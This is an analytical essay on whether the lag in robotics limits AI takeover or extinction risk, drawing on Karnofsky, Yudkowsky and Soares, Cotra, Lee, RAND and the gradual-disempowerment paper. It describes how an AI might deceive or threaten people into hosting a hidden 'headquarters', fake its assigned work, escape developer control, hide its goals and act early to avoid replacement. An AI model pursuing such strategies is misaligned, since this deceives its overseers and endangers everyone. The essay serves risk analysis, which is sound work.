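An AI may be able to do serious harm without robots. Cities run their water and electricity through computers, and an AI that broke into those computers could cut off the supply. Taking control is harder because it has to last, so people must keep obeying the AI or at least be unable to take back what it holds. Running without people (*self-sufficiency*) requires by far the most physical work, since something has to mend power lines, dig up ore and replace worn-out chips. People often show that AI is far from self-sufficient and wrongly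 conclude that it can't take control or do serious damage.

### An army of copies

In a 2022 Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky considers whether AI could defeat humanity, not whether it would try. He defines defeat as AI killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He imagines an AI, developed around 2036, that has no body but can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer.

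He starts by assuming that training this AI takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. The computers that trained the AI could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers.

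People could switch off the computers an AI runs on, so Karnofsky thinks it would first look for a safe site, which he calls an "AI headquarters". It could pay, deceive or threaten people into renting land and servers in their own names, so that the authorities would see only ordinary human property. It could also stay on a company's servers and fake the work it was supposed to be doing. If armies already let AI operate their drones, it might use those to defend a site. None of these methods requires robots dexterous enough to do household chores.

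Physical work becomes important again in the last stage, when the AI tries to overpower everyone else. Karnofsky suggests that it could build weapons and robots at its headquarters, or persuade people to manufacture robots with hidden access for it. Either approach would require capable robots or many human workers. He also suggests that the AI could break into other people's computers and disable their equipment, which would require neither.

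The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that AI systems worldwide would side with one another. Governments and companies would have AI too, and if even some of it stayed loyal, it could help them find the headquarters. Karnofsky grants that such a balance of power is a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI, but says the objection fails if the systems share goals that conflict with ours. He assumes for the sake of argument that they do.

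### Yudkowsky and Soares's faster version

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI far more intelligent than people would kill everyone. They illustrate this with a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes its developer's control and acts through the internet and people before it has machines of its own.

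Karnofsky's AI wins by numbers and needs only human-level ability, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's AI wins by being much cleverer than people and uses them temporarily to build something better. In an earlier question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, a listener had objected that even in Yudkowsky's own scenario, the AI relied on people to act for it. In *Transcript*, a record of the session, Yudkowsky responds by asking the audience to imagine a billion geniuses who think 10,000 times faster than people and start with only an internet connection. He expects that they would find plenty of people willing to help but would not be content to depend on them, so they would build a physical presence of their own.

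That presence could come from machines unlike today's robots. In her debate with Lee, Cotra describes a scenario in which very intelligent AI directs people and robots in laboratory research and develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines would get around the shortage of capable robot hands. She thinks no one can assign this scenario a very low probability. Lee doubts that even AI far smarter than people would discover radically new technology so quickly.

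Robot experiments are slow, and even a much better scientist has to wait for each result, which gives Lee's doubt some support. But nobody has experience of research by something much more intelligent than people, so the lag is poor evidence about how soon an AI could invent a substitute for ordinary robots, though it is good evidence about how soon an AI could use them.

### What AI agents have got people to do

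Both versions depend at first on human helpers, and there is now some evidence on how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) recruit them. In spring 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set the prices and asked employees of a partner company to fill the shelves. The people who did this physical work had agreed beforehand to help. The shop lost money.

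A marketplace called RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire strangers. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. By then, the site had more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. The company says on Y Combinator's website that it is also experimenting with an AI-managed laundromat.

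*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) gives the most careful count, covering all 303 jobs visible on the site on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them through channels meant for programs, and people had apparently posted the other 204 through the website. The site marked 37 jobs as completed, but only two of those had a record of a worker filling a place. Of the 12,049 places on offer, workers had filled 295, mostly in social-media campaigns.

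Plenty of people were willing to do the work. The 303 jobs drew 50,953 applications, and the median pay was $25. But the site lacked employers who followed through. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a job required and sent proof, but never got a reply or any money. The Ars Technica reporter in *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also earned nothing.

It is unclear how many of the 99 jobs came from an AI acting on its own initiative. A person can use the same channels, and Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out a human operator behind any of the agents. Brenner, a researcher quoted by The Debrief, said the agents appeared to follow their operators' instructions and spend the operators' money. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told the same outlet people could use AI to hire workers on any website.

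The study's more worrying finding is that workers could see the task but not whether a person or a machine was paying for it. The site labelled 300 of the 303 employers as human, including all those that used the channels meant for programs. Simple filters flagged 52 jobs as possible abuse, such as opening accounts fraudulently or standing in for someone in an identity check, and only one was a false alarm. This doesn't show that agents are worse employers than people, since earlier research had found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people did the hiring.

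These cases make the first steps of Karnofsky's argument more plausible, because they show that software can find strangers, give them instructions and pay them without meeting them. But delivering beer is very different from guarding a secret site for years, and none of these agents is known to have recruited people for a plan that its operator opposed. An honest delivery driver might unwittingly carry one part of a weapon, but it would be much harder to keep hundreds of builders, electricians and guards from asking what the site was for.

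### Why an AI might need people alive

The strongest argument that the lag in robotics protects people is that an AI would soon stop running if it killed everyone while its chips, electricity and repairs still depended on human work.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), Cotra defines self-sufficiency as the point at which an AI population could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. That population would need machines that can mine quartz, turn it into chips, run the power plants and repair one another. Cotra considers self-sufficiency a requirement for AI to wipe out humanity.

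An AI running without human help would probably lose its electricity supply before it lost most of its chips. If 5% of its working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after 13 years. But a gas-fired power plant would stop as soon as its fuel ran out, and a storm could bring down a power line at any time. To survive even a few years alone, the AI would need robots that could make unplanned repairs in places not set up for them. Such repairs require manipulation with transfer, the skill in which robots lag most.

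Lee adds that much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan each know how to set up a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, since chip production is already too low to meet demand. She also expects future AI to work out what is missing by trial and error. Her reply is convincing for the most profitable machines, but less convincing for the thousands of ordinary products that a chip factory also depends on.

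Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but nobody has done a proper count. If the number were 50 million and machines took over 99% of the work, 500,000 people could do the rest, as long as it was easy to divide among them. If machines took over 99.9%, 50,000 people would be enough.

Lee objects that the remaining work is spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile. Keeping one person on duty at all hours at each of 10,000 mines, plants and cable stations would take about 42,000 people working 40 hours a week, even if they were rarely busy.

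An AI that needs 50 million people can't coerce them all without controlling something like a state, but Cotra points out that one that needs only a few thousand could bribe or threaten them. An AI's need for people therefore offers less protection as automation spreads, even if robots never manage the last few jobs.

### RAND's four requirements

In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed it, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change, and asked only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

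Extinction was a demanding standard. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but they could not rule out extinction by the other two routes. Either would be extremely difficult and could not happen by accident.

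They concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four of the following:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to carry on without people to support it.

The robotics lag mainly affects the last requirement. An AI would have to keep working after society began to collapse, because it would still have to reach isolated survivors. The second requirement may involve existing weapons or factories, which an AI could control by breaking into computers or by working through the people who already run those weapons or factories. The other two requirements don't need robots.

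RAND's list covers what an AI would need to cause human extinction, and an AI could take power without meeting every requirement. It would not need the objective of killing everyone, and it could keep human workers in their jobs, so the fourth requirement doesn't prove that AI can't take over. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally, but he opposes halting AI development because people would lose the benefits.

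### Waiting, or keeping people at work

An AI that still needed people could wait before trying to take power. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which most people who hate a government don't attack it until they see a real chance of winning. While the AI waited, it would do useful work, and its owners would give it more computers, robots and responsibility.

Waiting carries risks for the AI too. Researchers might discover its goals, or its owners might replace it with a newer model that doesn't share them. An AI that expected to be shut down next year might act early, even with a poor chance of success. The protection from a delay in robotics therefore depends on how people use the time. A ten-year delay would help much more if researchers learned to detect hidden goals during it.

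Alternatively, an AI could take control without being self-sufficient if it kept people working. In British India, a small number of foreign officials and soldiers governed hundreds of millions of people and depended on their labour. Most of the police were Indian. The rulers needed Indians' cooperation, and their power weakened when enough people withdrew it.

AI might need less skill from its workers than earlier rulers did, because it could coach them through each step, as in the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion. Lee accepts that people with cameras and earpieces could run a whole society on an AI's instructions a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts that people would put up with it. Whether they would is the main uncertainty. Workers could take out their earpieces, so the AI would need guards to stop them, and many of those guards would have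 to be people for as long as robots can't arrest anyone.

### Losing control without a takeover

Humanity could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, competition would push every company and state to use it.

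Wages make up around 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If companies stopped paying people for work, most households would have much less to spend, and production would shift towards whatever AI owners or AI systems were buying. People might still be comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, energy or land.

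Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, would make citizens depend on payments from a government that lives off AI profits and no longer needs their taxes. In some oil-rich states, rulers already have less reason to give taxpayers a say because they can live on oil money. An automated army would remove another reason to listen to the public, because the government would no longer depend on soldiers who could refuse orders.

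This argument depends on AI replacing people in most jobs, so the robotics lag matters. As long as robots can't repair pipes or dig trenches, the people who do such work can still earn wages and go on strike. In one of the paper's illustrations, wages rise while some tasks still require people, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers could therefore be better paid than ever shortly before they lose their bargaining power, and would have little reason to demand protection in time.

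The lag in robotics protects people's other sources of influence less well. Without robots, AI could still write most of the news, draft laws and decide where companies invest. Plumbers and other manual workers would then be well paid, but few people would understand the country's important decisions.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. This assumption is a serious weakness, because millions of people who lost their jobs might vote for restrictions, and strikes or sabotage could halt the building of data centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion against such resistance, but they don't show that the companies would win. Their argument is therefore stronger evidence that the incentives are dangerous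 than that people would end up disempowered.

### If capable robots came ten years later

One way to test how much each argument depends on robots is to suppose that AI software improves as expected but robots able to do most human physical work arrive ten years late.

| Argument | What ten years' delay would change |
|---|---|
| AI does harm through computers and existing machines | Almost nothing |
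| AI gains control through human helpers (Karnofsky) | Little at first, but it would need human builders and guards for longer |
| AI invents its own physical technology (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Little if the technology doesn't depend on robots |
| AI can't survive without people (Cotra, RAND) | The protection would last up to ten years longer |
| AI waits for robots | People would have ten more years to discover its goals |
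| AI keeps people working under its control | The AI would depend on their cooperation for longer |
| People gradually lose influence (Kulveit and colleagues) | Manual workers and soldiers would keep their bargaining power, while office workers might not |

The delay in robotics would matter most for the risk of human extinction, because an AI that killed everyone would need to keep itself running without human help. Even then, the delay protects only against an AI that understands its dependence on people. One that misjudged how long its power supply would last, or that didn't value its own survival, might still attack, and its later failure would come too late to prevent extinction.

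The cause of the delay would also matter, because better hands have to be manufactured, while companies can send better software to existing robots at once. If only the software was poor, companies might keep selling robots for simple jobs in the meantime. A longer lag could then end more suddenly, with more robots already in homes and warehouses. RAND warns that a single software update could one day put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI.

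RAND has also studied how a government might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which participants played senior US national security officials facing a "robot insurgency". According to RAND, the AI in that scenario controlled robots and drones as well as the systems that run water and power supplies, which it could have disrupted without any robots.
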